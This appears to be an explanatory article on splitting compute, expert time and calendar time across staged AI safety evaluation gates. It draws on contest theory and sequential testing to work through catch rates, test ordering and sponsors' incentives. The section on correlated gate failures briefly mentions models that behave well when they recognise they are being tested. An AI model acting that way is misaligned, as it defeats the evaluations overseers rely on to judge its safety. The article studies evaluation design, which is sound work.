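# Dividing a limited evaluation budget across sequential safety tests

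## What it means to divide a testing budget across gates

AI developers usually test a new model in stages before they release it, starting with quick automatic tests and ending with slow, expensive ones. Each stage uses computing power, money and skilled people's time, so testers have to decide how much to spend on each. Spending too little on the early stages may let dangerous models through, or waste expensive tests on models that a better early test would have stopped, but spending too much on them may leave little for the long tests, where some dangers first appear.

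A *gate* is a test, or group of tests, that a model must pass before it moves on. The *candidate* is the model under test, which may be a finished system or a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). A *trial* is one run of a test, such as one prompt, one attack attempt or one agent task. The *tester* runs the gates and pays for the trials. The *sponsor* is whoever wants the candidate to pass and spends effort preparing it.

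### A pipeline with three gates

One possible pipeline starts with automated question sets, in which software puts fixed questions to the candidate and scores the answers. The second gate is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or attack programs try to make the candidate misbehave. The last gate is either long tasks, in which the candidate acts as an agent and takes many steps with tools such as a command line, or studies that measure how much the candidate helps people do something dangerous.

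These methods are standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In a controlled trial, one group has the model and another has, say, only web search. The order is also fairly standard, though not fixed. *Safactory* (2026), which describes infrastructure for training and testing agents, has a five-level progression that starts with static questions, then adds adversarial tests and later sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent's actions have observable consequences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead puts sandboxed tool use before red-teaming.

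Question sets mostly use compute, and often little of it. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees per model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Later work found that a hundredth of the compute, or even less, gave nearly the same ranking of models. A safety verdict is harder to preserve than a ranking when a test is shortened. If only one question in ten thousand draws out the dangerous answer, the shorter test will probably omit that question.

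Adversarial testing depends on experts' time. Software can produce attacks in bulk, but human experts still carry out many of these exercises, and extra graphics processors cannot make up for a shortage of virologists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives rough durations. Comparisons that rest mostly on automated benchmarks take days. "Bottleneck assessments", which often include red-teaming, test whether a model has a particular skill that novices lack and would need to cause severe harm. These take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

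Compute costs rise again, to a much higher level, when tests involve long agent tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times, to make the results statistically credible, would cost roughly $320,000. Methods that shrink question sets a hundredfold reduce the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 3.5 at most. A single pass through an agent benchmark can cost a few hundred dollars, and *EarlyEval* (2026), which presents a method for stopping agent runs once their outcome looks predictable, notes that a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

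Cutting these runs short can hide the capability the tester is looking for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents on cybersecurity tasks with different limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. No model tested could finish one particular simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. A tester who stops at five million would record a failure on these tasks, and in a test for dangerous capabilities, that failure counts as evidence that the model is safe.

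Studies with people are slower still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that measured how much a pre-release model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Of more than 7,000 people invited, over 2,000 registered, and vetting left 527 usable "red teams". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the time for a laboratory study, from designing a protocol to interpreting results, at weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for every new release.

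Of the resources in a testing budget, calendar time is the hardest to increase with money. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers had between less than a week and more than 20 business days with a model before its release. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days where they used to get weeks. They often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, so extra money would not buy them more trials. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law requiring developers to wait at least ten days at first, and possibly 90 later, before using a new checkpoint internally for anything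 except safety testing, partly because some problems of more capable models are hard to bring out in a short test.

A testing budget is made up of compute, expert time and calendar time, which are hard to substitute for one another. Most of the theory assumes a single budget that the tester can move freely between gates, an assumption that fits compute much better than the other two.

### How errors add up

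A gate makes a *false pass* when it lets an unsafe candidate through and a *false rejection* when it stops a safe one. In tests for dangerous capabilities, these are usually called false negatives and false positives, respectively, because a "positive" result means that the test found a danger. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and better access reduce both errors, since testers can debug and re-run their tests.

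Running more trials at a single gate makes it more likely to catch a rare failure. Suppose a candidate does something catastrophic once in every 1,000 tasks, which Qi and colleagues report is about the limit many teams set for high-risk scenarios. If trials are independent, the candidate has a 74% chance of getting through 300 of them without incident, and a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of just under $2 a run, 3,000 trials cost about $5,500. On a benchmark where the agent must replicate a research paper, at about $400 per attempt, they would cost $1.2 million. Testers can therefore afford near-certainty about rare failures in short tasks, but rarely in long ones.

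Now put three gates in a row, and suppose that each one catches 80% of unsafe candidates and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. (The figures are invented; nobody has published such rates for a real pipeline of this kind.) If the gates err independently, so that getting past one gate says nothing about the chance of getting past the next, the share of unsafe candidates that slips through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three gates miss the same candidates, the share is 20%, and the tester has paid for two gates that catch nothing new. Here is how 1,000 candidates would fare if 100 of them were unsafe:

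| | Unsafe, independent misses | Unsafe, identical misses | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| After question sets | 20 | 20 | 855 |
| After adversarial testing | 4 | 20 | 812 |
| After long tasks | 0.8 | 20 | 772 |

Among the candidates that pass all three gates, about one in 1,000 is unsafe in the independent case and one in 40 in the other. The last column shows the share of safe candidates rejected. Three gates that each reject 5% of safe candidates together reject about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if their rejections are independent, but only 5% if they all reject the same ones.

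Real gates presumably fall in between. If adversarial testing and long tasks each caught only half of the unsafe candidates that reached them, 5% would get out, six times the figure obtained by multiplying the headline rates. A tester needs to know how well a later gate catches the candidates that earlier gates missed, which is much harder to measure than its overall catch rate.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same arithmetic to ten techniques for making models safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases; if they are perfectly correlated, once in ten. The paper sets safety evaluations aside, but extending the point to gates seems fair. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share ways of failing. Tests have at least one obvious candidate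 for a shared failure, since a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could get past all three gates. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are starting to learn when they are under evaluation.

Suppose the tester can afford to raise the catch rate of one of the three gates from 80% to 90%. If the gates' misses are independent, this halves the share that slips through, from 0.8% to 0.4%, whichever gate is improved. The case for spending early therefore depends on what an improvement costs at each gate and on how many expensive trials the tester saves when a cheap gate stops a candidate. The rule for ordering tests rests on the same tradeoff. If the gates' misses are identical, raising all three to 90% leaves 10% slipping through, the same as raising only one. The extra money then helps only if it buys a different kind of test.

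All of this assumes a pipeline that stops a candidate at its first failure. *Frontier Capability Assessments* instead describes a sequence in which a model can be cleared early if it scores clearly below an older model already considered safe. Only more capable models go on to bottleneck assessments and then to full simulations of a threat. One wrong clearance is therefore enough to let a dangerous model through. If each of three independent gates wrongly cleared 20% of the dangerous models that reached it, 49% of the dangerous models entering the pipeline would be cleared (1 − 0.8³). The Frontier Model Forum does not make this calculation, but it reports that developers may send too many models on for further assessment, on the grounds that missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. It also cautions that real assessments often run in parallel or loop back.

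### Three problems that look alike

People in different positions can ask how to divide a budget across gates, and a correct answer for one can be bad advice for another.

To find out whether a single candidate model is safe, a tester has to choose which tests to run, in what order, with how many trials each, and when to stop. In the theory of sequential testing, the tester makes these choices by weighing the resources each further test would use against the chance that its result will change the decision.

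A tester with many candidates has a screening problem. For example, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models for studying training. It comprises 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, 2,464 in all, and testing every checkpoint can cost more than the original training did. The sensible approach is to test every candidate briefly and then test a few closely. Hugging Face describes one such procedure, Flash-HELM, which saves its high-resolution tests for the top candidates. The relevant theory is best-arm identification, a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to find the best of many options with a limited number of samples. In screening, a false rejection may do little harm if an equally good candidate survives, but a tester with a single candidate has no other to fall back on.

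The sponsor's problem differs from the others. Suppose several teams inside a company are each preparing a model, but only one model can be released. Each team has a limited amount of effort to put into getting its model through the gates, and effort spent before the first gate can't be used for the second. Whether a model survives depends partly on what the rival teams spend. Economists call this an elimination contest, a game in which rivals spend resources in each round and the losers of a round leave. They work out what each rival should spend given what the others are likely to do. Hardly anyone has applied their results directly to AI safety tests. One obstacle is that a gate with a fixed safety threshold can pass every candidate or none, whereas contest theory applies when places are limited.

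A finding that contestants do best by spending early is no reason for a tester to run more trials early, because a tester should be trying to learn whether the candidate deserves to survive, not helping it survive as a sponsor would. The two roles are easy to confuse because one company often fills both. Much safety testing still takes place inside the firms that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports, although most leading developers keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and time, and Chan said of their position that "you have to stay on their good side."

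### Front-loading

*Front-loading* means spending more of the total budget on early stages than on late ones. When candidates drop out along the way, total spending and spending per candidate can follow different patterns. Suppose a tester spends $10,000 at each of three gates, and 100 candidates enter the first, 20 reach the second and five reach the third. This is not front-loading because the totals are equal, but spending per candidate rises from $100 to $500 to $2,000. Looking only at a candidate that reached the third gate would therefore suggest that the tester spends most of the budget late.

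The question is under what conditions early gates should get more of a *fixed budget*, meaning a total that its owner can move between stages but cannot increase or use for anything else. The last condition matters because a sponsor who can put leftover money into the next product has a reason to hold back at every gate. A tester has no such reason if unused compute expires on release day.

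## Models of elimination contests with fixed budgets

Contest theory deals with the sponsor's problem, with the sponsor as a "player" in the contest. Most economists who study elimination contests let players spend as much as they like but count that spending as a cost to them. Chiappinelli (2014), in *An elimination contest with non-sunk bids*, found only a handful of papers in which players have a limited budget to spread over the rounds. The examples of players in this literature are athletes, election candidates and firms.

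### Four equal players and two rounds

Four players meet in two semi-finals, and the winners meet in a final. Each player starts with a budget of 1, and any of it left unspent when the contest ends is worth nothing. If a player spends x in a round and the opponent spends y, the player wins that round with probability x/(x + y). This formula is a *contest success function*, which converts the players' spending into their chances of winning a round. It is the usual choice and comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle, where someone who buys three of the four tickets has a three-in-four chance of winning.

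The winner of the final gets a prize V₁ and the loser of the final gets V₂, while the losing semi-finalists get nothing. Since leftover money is worthless, both finalists spend everything they still have, so the only real decision is how much to spend in the semi-final. Suppose the other three players each spend y there. A player who spends x can then expect to win

x/(x + y) × [V₂ + (V₁ − V₂) × (1 − x)/((1 − x) + (1 − y))]

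The fraction in front is the chance of reaching the final. The bracket is the value of being in the final, which is a guaranteed V₂ plus a chance of winning the difference between the two prizes.

In a symmetric equilibrium, all players spend the same amount and none of them would gain by changing it alone. To find that amount, differentiate the expression with respect to x, set the result to zero and then put y = x. A little extra money in the semi-final raises the chance of winning it at a rate of 1/(4x), and a win is worth (V₁ + V₂)/2, the average of the two prizes. Taking the same money out of the final lowers the chance of winning there at a rate of 1/(4(1 − x)), with V₁ − V₂ at stake, but the player reaches the final only half the time. The gain equals the loss when

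(V₁ + V₂)/2 × 1/(4x) = 1/2 × (V₁ − V₂) × 1/(4(1 − x))

and solving for x gives

x = 1/2 + V₂/(2V₁)

(The expected winnings are a concave function of x, so this is a maximum.) When V₂ is zero, the contest is *winner-take-all*: only the winner of the final receives anything, and the players split their budgets evenly between the two rounds. Any reward for reaching the final causes front-loading. If the runner-up gets half as much as the winner, everyone spends three quarters of the budget in the semi-final. If the two prizes are equal, everyone spends the whole budget there, because the result of the final no longer matters.

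An example with V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1/2 shows why no player saves more for the final. If all four players spend three quarters of their budgets in the semi-final, each expects 0.375, a quarter of the total prize money. A player who splits evenly against three such opponents would reach the final only 40% of the time and win two thirds of the finals they reached, and so expects 0.333. If all four agreed to split evenly, each would again expect 0.375, so front-loading gains the group nothing. But the agreement would not hold, because a player who broke it by spending three quarters in the semi-final would expect 0.4.

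In this formula, equal players spend on each round in proportion to the stake there multiplied by their chance of reaching it, and the same reading helps with the other models. Under winner-take-all, everyone plays the semi-final, where a win is worth half the prize, and each player has a one-half chance of reaching the final, where the whole prize is at stake. The two products are equal, so players spend equally on both rounds. A runner-up's prize raises the stake in the semi-final and lowers it in the final. If the raffle uses spending raised to a power between 0 and 1, which gives luck a larger part, the power multiplies both sides of the equation and drops out, so the split between rounds doesn't change.

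The economist Alexander Matros (2001), in *Elimination cup tournaments with player endowment*, proved for any number of rounds that players with a fixed endowment spend a larger share of it in early rounds than in later ones. The exception is winner-take-all, when they spread it evenly. Matros (2004), in *Players with Fixed Resources in Elimination Tournaments*, treats the two-round case. Under winner-take-all, a player tries to maximise the chance of winning the whole contest, which is the product of the chances of winning each round. Against opponents who spend the same amount in every round, a player maximises that product by doing the same.

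Prizes for the lower places make spending fall more steeply from round to round. Suppose eight players compete over three rounds, with a prize of 1 for the winner, 1/2 for the runner-up, 1/4 for each losing semi-finalist and nothing for the rest. If the players have to fix their plans in advance, multiplying each round's stake by the chance of reaching that round gives 4/7 of the budget to the first round, 2/7 to the second and 1/7 to the final. Spending halves each round even though the prize doubles from losing semi-finalist to runner-up and again from runner-up to winner.

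De Roos, Matros and Smirnov (2024), in *Elimination tournaments with resource constraints*, give conditions under which a symmetric equilibrium exists and is unique for a broad class of contests with equal budgets. They confirm the even split under winner-take-all but also construct examples with several equilibria. In these examples, the budgets and prizes are not enough to predict how players will spend, because there is more than one spending pattern from which no player gains by deviating if everyone else is expected to follow it. The two-round raffle does not have this problem, because its equation has a single solution.

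### Effort that partly recovers

In the models above, each unit of effort reduces the remaining budget by one unit. Athletes, however, recover some of their strength between matches, and *Effort Allocations in Elimination Tournaments* (Sela, 2021) adds this recovery to the winner-take-all raffle. Each of 2ⁿ equal players starts with a budget v and faces up to n rounds. Each unit of effort reduces the budget for later rounds by only α units, where α is a "fatigue parameter" below 1. In equilibrium, players spend v/(nα) in every round except the last, where they spend v/n.

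With three rounds, a budget of 1 and α = 0.8, this gives an effort of 0.417 in the first round, 0.417 in the semi-final and 0.333 in the final. The sum is 1.167, more than the original budget, because the player recovers a fifth of the effort from each of the first two rounds. Each of those rounds therefore uses up 0.8 × 0.417, or one third of the budget, and the final uses up the remaining third. The budget is still split evenly, and the early rounds get more effort only because the player can reuse what is recovered from them, while effort recovered after the final has no value.

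Sela states that the result holds whenever α is above 1/n, but that condition looks too weak for contests of more than two rounds. A player reaches the semi-final with only 2v/n left, so they can't spend v/(nα) there unless α is at least 1/2. With three rounds, α = 0.4 and a starting budget of 1, for example, the formula gives semi-final spending of 0.83, but the player has only 0.67. Working backwards from the final within that limit gives spending of 0.83, 0.67 and 0.40, which falls every round. The flat pattern therefore holds only in contests where players lose at least half of the effort they spend.

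### When the bigger spender always wins

Matros's 2004 paper also covers a contest without luck, in which whoever spends more in a match wins it. The players have different budgets, which they keep private. With two rounds, every player spends at least a third of their budget in the first. Under winner-take-all, they spend exactly a third and save the rest for the final, whereas the same prize scheme produced an even split in the raffle.

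Players spend one third of their budget in the semi-final and twice as much in the final. This is because winning the semi-final requires being richer than one rival, while winning the final requires being richer than two, since the opponent there has also beaten someone. Suppose that budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the other players all spend a share c in the semi-final, and that a player with budget B spends cz there. This player wins the semi-final with probability z and the final with probability ((B − cz)/(1 − c))². The player will choose the same share as everyone else only if the product of these probabilities peaks at z = B, which requires c = 1/3. In the raffle with equal budgets, by contrast, survivors started no richer than anyone else.

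*Competitive Burnout* (Amegashie, Cadsby and Song, 2005) analyses a two-stage contest in which all players have the same budget and everyone knows it. All the players compete together in the first stage, the highest bidders advance to the second, and the highest bidder there wins the only prize. Ties are broken at random. The budget caps each player's total spending over the two stages, but it isn't fixed in the strict sense, because players keep whatever they don't spend.

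Suppose four players compete for two places in the final, with a prize of 16 and a cap of 3, and everyone bids 1 in the first stage, planning to bid the other 2 in the final. A player who bids slightly less than 1 is eliminated, while one who bids slightly more is sure to reach the final but has less money left than the opponent and can expect to gain nothing there. Nobody therefore wants to change their bid alone. The same argument applies to any shared first-stage bid from 0 to the full cap, so each can be an equilibrium if the prize is large enough to keep the players in.

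Spending the whole budget in the first stage is called *burnout*. If all four players do this, the finalists have nothing left to bid and a coin toss decides who wins the prize. Each player then expects a net gain of 1, compared with 2.5 if they all wait for the final, because all four spend their budget of 3 instead of only the two finalists.

Amegashie and colleagues nevertheless single out burnout, using a stricter test called coalition-proofness. A coalition-proof equilibrium must withstand not only one player changing plans alone, as any equilibrium must, but also a group changing plans together, provided that no members of the group would then want to betray the others. When everyone bids 1, two players who secretly agree to bid slightly more are certain to meet in the final, and each expects to gain 5 instead of 2. Neither can do better by cheating the other, since both are already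 sure of their places. The same agreement works against every first-stage bid except the full 3, which nobody can exceed. Burnout is therefore the only one of these equilibria that is coalition-proof, even though every player in the example would prefer any of the others.

If unspent money were worthless, each player in the example would expect 4 whatever the first-stage bid, so burnout would not lower their expected payoff. A pair could still raise its expectation from 4 to 8 by jointly outbidding the others, and burnout would still be the only outcome safe from such pairs.

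The theory of Amegashie and colleagues has equilibria in which players spend nothing in the first stage, and only an additional assumption about coalitions selects burnout. Sela (2021), in *Resource Allocations in Multi-Stage Contests*, therefore overstates the result by citing their work as showing that players with equal fixed resources spend more in the initial rounds. Chiappinelli's wording, that full burnout *can* happen in equilibrium, is more accurate. In the experiment that accompanied the theory, burnout emerged among eight players but not among four.

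Chiappinelli's own model is also a two-stage contest in which the highest bidders advance, but the players value the prize differently, which changes the outcome. Everyone knows the valuations, and nobody will spend more in total than the prize is worth to them. In the only equilibrium, the strongest player makes a small bid in the first stage, the others see no point in competing and bid zero, and the strongest player keeps most of their money for the second stage. The first stage therefore selects poorly, because the remaining places do not reliably go to the next-strongest players.

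### Favourites and underdogs

*Early round upsets and championship blowouts* (Harbaugh and Klumpp, 2004) uses the winner-take-all raffle with four players and a budget of 1 each, but makes two players stronger. Each semi-final pairs a favourite with an underdog. If the favourite is g times as able as the underdog, and they spend s and w respectively, the favourite wins with probability gs/(gs + w). Greater ability can mean using the same resources better or having more resources, since the two are equivalent in the model.

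When favourites are four times as able, they spend 0.397 in the semi-final and underdogs spend 0.529. If both spent the same amount, the underdog would have a 20% chance of winning. The difference in spending raises that chance to 0.529/(4 × 0.397 + 0.529), or 25%. Harbaugh and Klumpp prove that underdogs outspend favourites in the semi-final in every symmetric equilibrium of the model, but never by enough to become the more likely winner.

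A favourite has reason to save for the final because it faces an underdog in the semi-final and will probably face the other favourite in the final. An underdog has less reason to save because it already faces a favourite in the semi-final. Its opponent in the final can't be stronger than that and may be weaker, if the other underdog has also won. A reward for the runner-up, which the model leaves out, would push underdogs still further towards early spending, because they are less likely to win the final.

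An underdog who meets a favourite in the final has less budget left (0.471 against 0.603), which raises the favourite's chance of winning from 80% to about 84%. Over the whole tournament, the extra upsets outweigh this advantage, and a favourite wins the title 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% if everyone splits their budget evenly between rounds. All of these effects disappear if each player gets a separate budget for each round, because players then can't save any for later. Harbaugh and Klumpp tested this prediction on college basketball, where a new rest day between rounds gave teams time to recover, and found that favourites' semi-final winning margins grew.

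*Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen, 1986), the founding paper of this literature, reaches the opposite conclusion about who tries harder. Its players have no fixed budget and can exert as much effort as they like, but effort lowers their payoff, so they weigh each round's effort against the value of winning that round. A favourite has a better chance in the final, so reaching it is worth more to them, and they try harder in the semi-final too. This reasoning fails with a fixed budget. The only drawback of holding back in the semi-final is then a greater risk of losing it, and the favourite can use the saved effort in the final, where it is needed most.

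Even equal players divide their effort differently when they buy it instead of drawing on a fixed budget. If the four equal players can buy effort at a price of 1 per unit, and the winner's prize is 1 with nothing for the runner-up, each finalist spends 1/4 and expects a net gain of 1/4. A semi-final win is therefore worth only 1/4, so each player spends 1/16 in the semi-final. Individual spending quadruples between the rounds, whereas a fixed budget gave an even split. This is because a player who loses in the semi-final, as happens half the time, keeps any unspent money but gets no use from the unspent part of a fixed budget.

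Rosen mainly studies prizes. In a career ladder with many rungs, people near the bottom work hard partly for the chance of all the later promotions. Near the top, few promotions remain, so people work less hard unless the top prize is disproportionately large. A large top prize can therefore keep effort from falling when effort is costly, but when budgets are fixed, it only moves spending from earlier rounds to later ones without raising anyone's total.

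The two kinds of model are the ends of a scale. Chiappinelli's review describes an intermediate model by Stein and Rapoport, in which effort is both costly and capped. The ratio of second-round to first-round spending is the same for any prize until the cap binds, after which a larger prize lowers it. The four players just described follow the same pattern if each has a cap of 1. They spend four times as much in the final as in the semi-final until the prize reaches 3.2. At a prize of 10 they spend about 42% of the budget in the semi-final, and they approach an even split as the prize grows further. A contest with costly effort therefore resembles one with a fixed budget when the prize is very large compared with what each player can spend.

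### Repeated battles and instalments

A contestant in an elimination contest is out after one defeat, whereas a contestant in a best-of-seven playoff series or a run of primary elections can lose some battles and still win. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) study two players with fixed, possibly unequal budgets who fight battles in sequence until one has won a majority. For a large class of contest success functions, including the raffle, each player spends the same amount in every battle, whatever the score.

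Players have a reason to save budget for the last battle, because it would decide the contest, and a reason to spend earlier, because the last battle may never take place. Klumpp and Konrad prove that these two effects cancel exactly. In a best-of-three contest between equal players, the winner of the first battle has a 75% chance of overall victory and the loser has a 25% chance, so the stake is one half. The second battle always takes place and also has a stake of one half, because the leader either wins the contest or returns to even odds. The third battle has the whole prize at stake but takes place only half the time. The stake multiplied by the chance that the battle takes place is therefore one half for all three battles, and each gets a third of the budget.

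In the other paper, on best-of-two and best-of-three contests in which effort partly recovers, Sela reports that when hardly any effort recovers, players use almost their whole budgets in the first two battles of a best-of-three and have nothing left for the third. This doesn't fit with the calculation above or with Klumpp and Konrad's solution for the case with no recovery, in which players use a third of their budget in each battle.

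The even-spending result depends on fixed budgets. Klumpp and Konrad contrast it with earlier models in which contestants can adjust their budgets before each battle. In those models, contestants spend more on the early battles, and an early win makes later wins more likely. Sela explains that the winner of the opening battle has more to gain from continuing than the loser has, so the loser cuts back or gives up, which makes later battles easier for the winner. A rival with a fixed budget has no reason to cut back, since money kept after a defeat is worthless.

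How players spread their spending also depends on the objective. Klumpp and Konrad point to an earlier model by Sela and Erez in which players have fixed budgets but collect a prize for every battle they win, instead of competing for a majority. Spending in that model falls over time. The prize for each battle works like the runner-up's prize in the elimination contest, since a player who values early wins for their own sake has less reason to save.

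Nathaniel and Hassin (2026), in *A Resource Allocation Tournament*, model a tournament without elimination. Every player meets every other player once, commits to a spending plan in advance, and wins a match by spending more on it. If players want as many points as possible, any split of the budget is an equilibrium with three players, but no fixed split is with four. Against three opponents who each spend a third of their budget on each match, a player can spend half on two matches and nothing on the other, and collect two points instead of the usual one and a half. Another split beats that plan, and the only symmetric equilibria have players choosing their amounts at random. An even split is therefore easy to exploit when the bigger spender always wins, though it is a natural choice when luck also affects the results.

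The players in these models all spend their own money. *Strategic budgets in sequential elimination contests* (Ghosh and Stong, 2018) separates the contestant, who wants only to win, from a backer, such as a donor to an election candidate, who provides the money and cares about the cost. If backers can contribute before each round, they start with small budgets and give more only if their contestant wins the preliminary round. If they have to provide everything at the start, total spending is higher, and it rises further when backers get part of the unspent money back after a defeat.

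In the four-player raffle with a prize of 1 for the winner alone, backers who pay in instalments give 1/16 before the semi-final and another 1/4 if their contestant survives. Total spending by all four is 0.75. If backers have to pay up front, each chooses only a total, and the contestant divides this fixed budget between the rounds. Each backer then gives 1/4, the contestants split it evenly, and total spending rises to 1, the full value of the prize. Compared with instalments, paying up front doubles spending in the semi-final and halves it in the final.

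### Assumptions, spending patterns and an illustration for sponsors

| Model | Main assumptions | Spending pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Matros; de Roos and colleagues | Equal fixed budgets, luck matters, winner-take-all | Equal in every round |
| Matros | The same, with a runner-up's prize | More in round one: 1/2 + V₂/(2V₁) of the budget |
| Matros | Private budgets, bigger spender wins, winner-take-all, two rounds | One third in round one |
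| Sela | Equal budgets, winner-take-all, up to half of effort recovers | Equal until the final, then less |
| Amegashie and colleagues | Equal caps, bigger spenders advance, unspent money has value | Any split; only burnout survives joint deviations |
| Chiappinelli | Unequal valuations, bigger spenders advance | Strongest player saves most for stage two |
| Harbaugh and Klumpp | Equal fixed budgets, unequal ability, winner-take-all | Underdogs spend more than favourites in the semi-final |
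| Rosen | Costly effort, no fixed budget, unequal ability | Favourites try harder than underdogs in the semi-final |
| Klumpp and Konrad | Fixed budgets, first to win a majority of battles | Equal in every battle |
| Earlier models that Klumpp and Konrad cite | Adjustable budgets, first to win a majority of battles | More in early battles |
| Nathaniel and Hassin | Fixed budgets, no elimination, bigger spender wins, four players seeking points | No stable fixed split |
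| Ghosh and Stong | Backers pay before each round | Little at first, more after a win |

The following application to AI testing is an illustration, not a result from these papers. Suppose four teams in a company each prepare a candidate model. Two candidates will advance from the question sets to adversarial testing, and the company will release one. A team whose candidate gets through the first gate may gain something even if the company never releases it. The company might use the model internally, publish its scores, give the team more compute for its next attempt or keep the candidate in reserve. These benefits correspond to the runner-up's prize. If they are worth half as much as a release, and the gates work like the two-round raffle, each team will spend three quarters of its effort preparing for the question sets and one quarter preparing for adversarial testing.

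The tradeoff would disappear if the company gave each team a separate budget for each gate, as in the model by Harbaugh and Klumpp. Work that carries over from one gate to the next, such as training a candidate to refuse dangerous requests, would favour an early start, like the recovering effort in Sela's model.

The reward for surviving a gate can distort spending even when candidates face a fixed safety threshold instead of rivals. Suppose a single team has a budget of 1 and faces two gates, and that spending x on either gate gives its candidate an x/(x + 1/2) chance of passing. If only a release counts, the team's best plan is to split its budget evenly. If passing only the first gate is worth half as much as a release, its best plan is to spend about 71% of the budget there.

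## Choosing the order and size of tests for one candidate

A tester with a single candidate must trade off the cost of testing against the risk of error. Contest theory's equilibrium reasoning no longer applies, because the tester has no rival to outspend. Statisticians and operations researchers have studied this tradeoff since the 1940s, mostly for factory inspection, medical diagnosis and submarine hunting. Few of their papers mention AI, so the worked examples with AI tests are illustrations with invented numbers.

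### Which test goes first

If one failure stops the candidate, the test results are independent, and the tester wants the lowest average cost, the best plan is to run the tests in increasing order of cost divided by the probability that the candidate fails. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the past 20 years of research, Ünlüyurt (2025) credits this rule to a 1972 paper on fault testing by R. Butterworth.

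The proof needs only two neighbouring tests. Test A costs a and the candidate fails it with probability f. Test B costs b and the candidate fails it with probability g. If A goes first, the tester always pays for A but pays for B only when the candidate passes A, so the pair costs

a + (1 − f) × b

on average. If B goes first, the pair costs b + (1 − g) × a. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when g × a is less than f × b, which is the same as saying that a/f is less than b/g. Swapping the pair changes nothing for the tests before it. It changes nothing for the tests after it either, because the candidate has to pass both A and B to get there, whichever came first. Any order that breaks the rule contains at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the bill. Repeating the swaps leads to the ratio order, so no other order can be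 cheaper.

For example, suppose a question set costs 1 and stops 1% of candidates, an attack exercise costs 10 and stops 20%, and a set of long agent tasks costs 100 and stops half. The ratios of cost to the share of candidates stopped are 100, 50 and 200, so the attack exercise goes first, then the question set, then the long tasks. The tester always pays 10, pays 1 more in 80% of cases and pays 100 more in 79.2% of cases, for an average of 90.0. The average is 90.1 if the cheapest test goes first and 105.4 if the most expensive does.

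Nearly all the saving comes from leaving the expensive test until last. Running the two cheap tests in the wrong order adds only 0.1 to the cost, so "cheapest first" is a decent rule of thumb. It fails when a cheap test rarely stops a candidate. If only one candidate in 1,000 failed the question set, the question set's ratio would be 1,000, and it would belong after the long tasks.

The order of the tests affects their total cost but not the outcome, because a candidate that would fail any of the three is rejected in every order. Reordering therefore cannot reduce false passes. The ratio also does not distinguish correct rejections from false ones, so a cheap test that rejected candidates at random would be placed early, even though the tester would do better to drop it.

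Some pipelines instead clear a candidate at its first good result, like the sequence that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The tester should then rank the tests by cost divided by the probability of *passing*. With the same three tests, the question set would go first and clear 99% of candidates, and the average cost would fall from 90.0 to 1.3. This saving is a strong incentive to use the design, even though one wrong clearance lets a dangerous model through.

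### Linked results, shared costs and uncertain odds

The ratio rule can fail when results are correlated. Suppose three tests cost 1 each. Test A stops 30% of candidates and test B stops 25%, all of whom A would also have stopped. Test C stops 20%, none of whom A or B would have caught. The ratio rule gives the order A, B, C, at an average cost of 2.4. But B finds nothing new after A, and running C before B costs only 2.2. (The tester could also drop B altogether.)

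Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for correlated tests is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple substitute is to pick, at each step, the test that catches the most remaining failures per unit of cost. Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter (2020) show in *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* that this kind of greedy rule never costs more than four times the optimum in a wide family of ordering problems. An earlier proof shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method has a better guarantee for one simplified problem in that family.

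These results are of limited use for AI pipelines because five gates can go in only 120 orders, and a computer can quickly calculate the cost of each. It is harder to learn which tests candidates tend to fail together, since few developers have put enough models through the same gates.

Even the separate failure probabilities are uncertain. If one of the last 20 candidates failed a test, a 95% confidence interval for the test's failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, study testers who know only such intervals and want to limit the average cost in the worst case. Their general problem, in which a system passes if at least k of its n tests pass, is difficult, but it has a simple solution when every test must be passed. Lower failure rates can never reduce the average cost, so the worst case is when every rate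 is at the bottom of its interval. The tester should therefore apply the ratio rule to those lowest rates.

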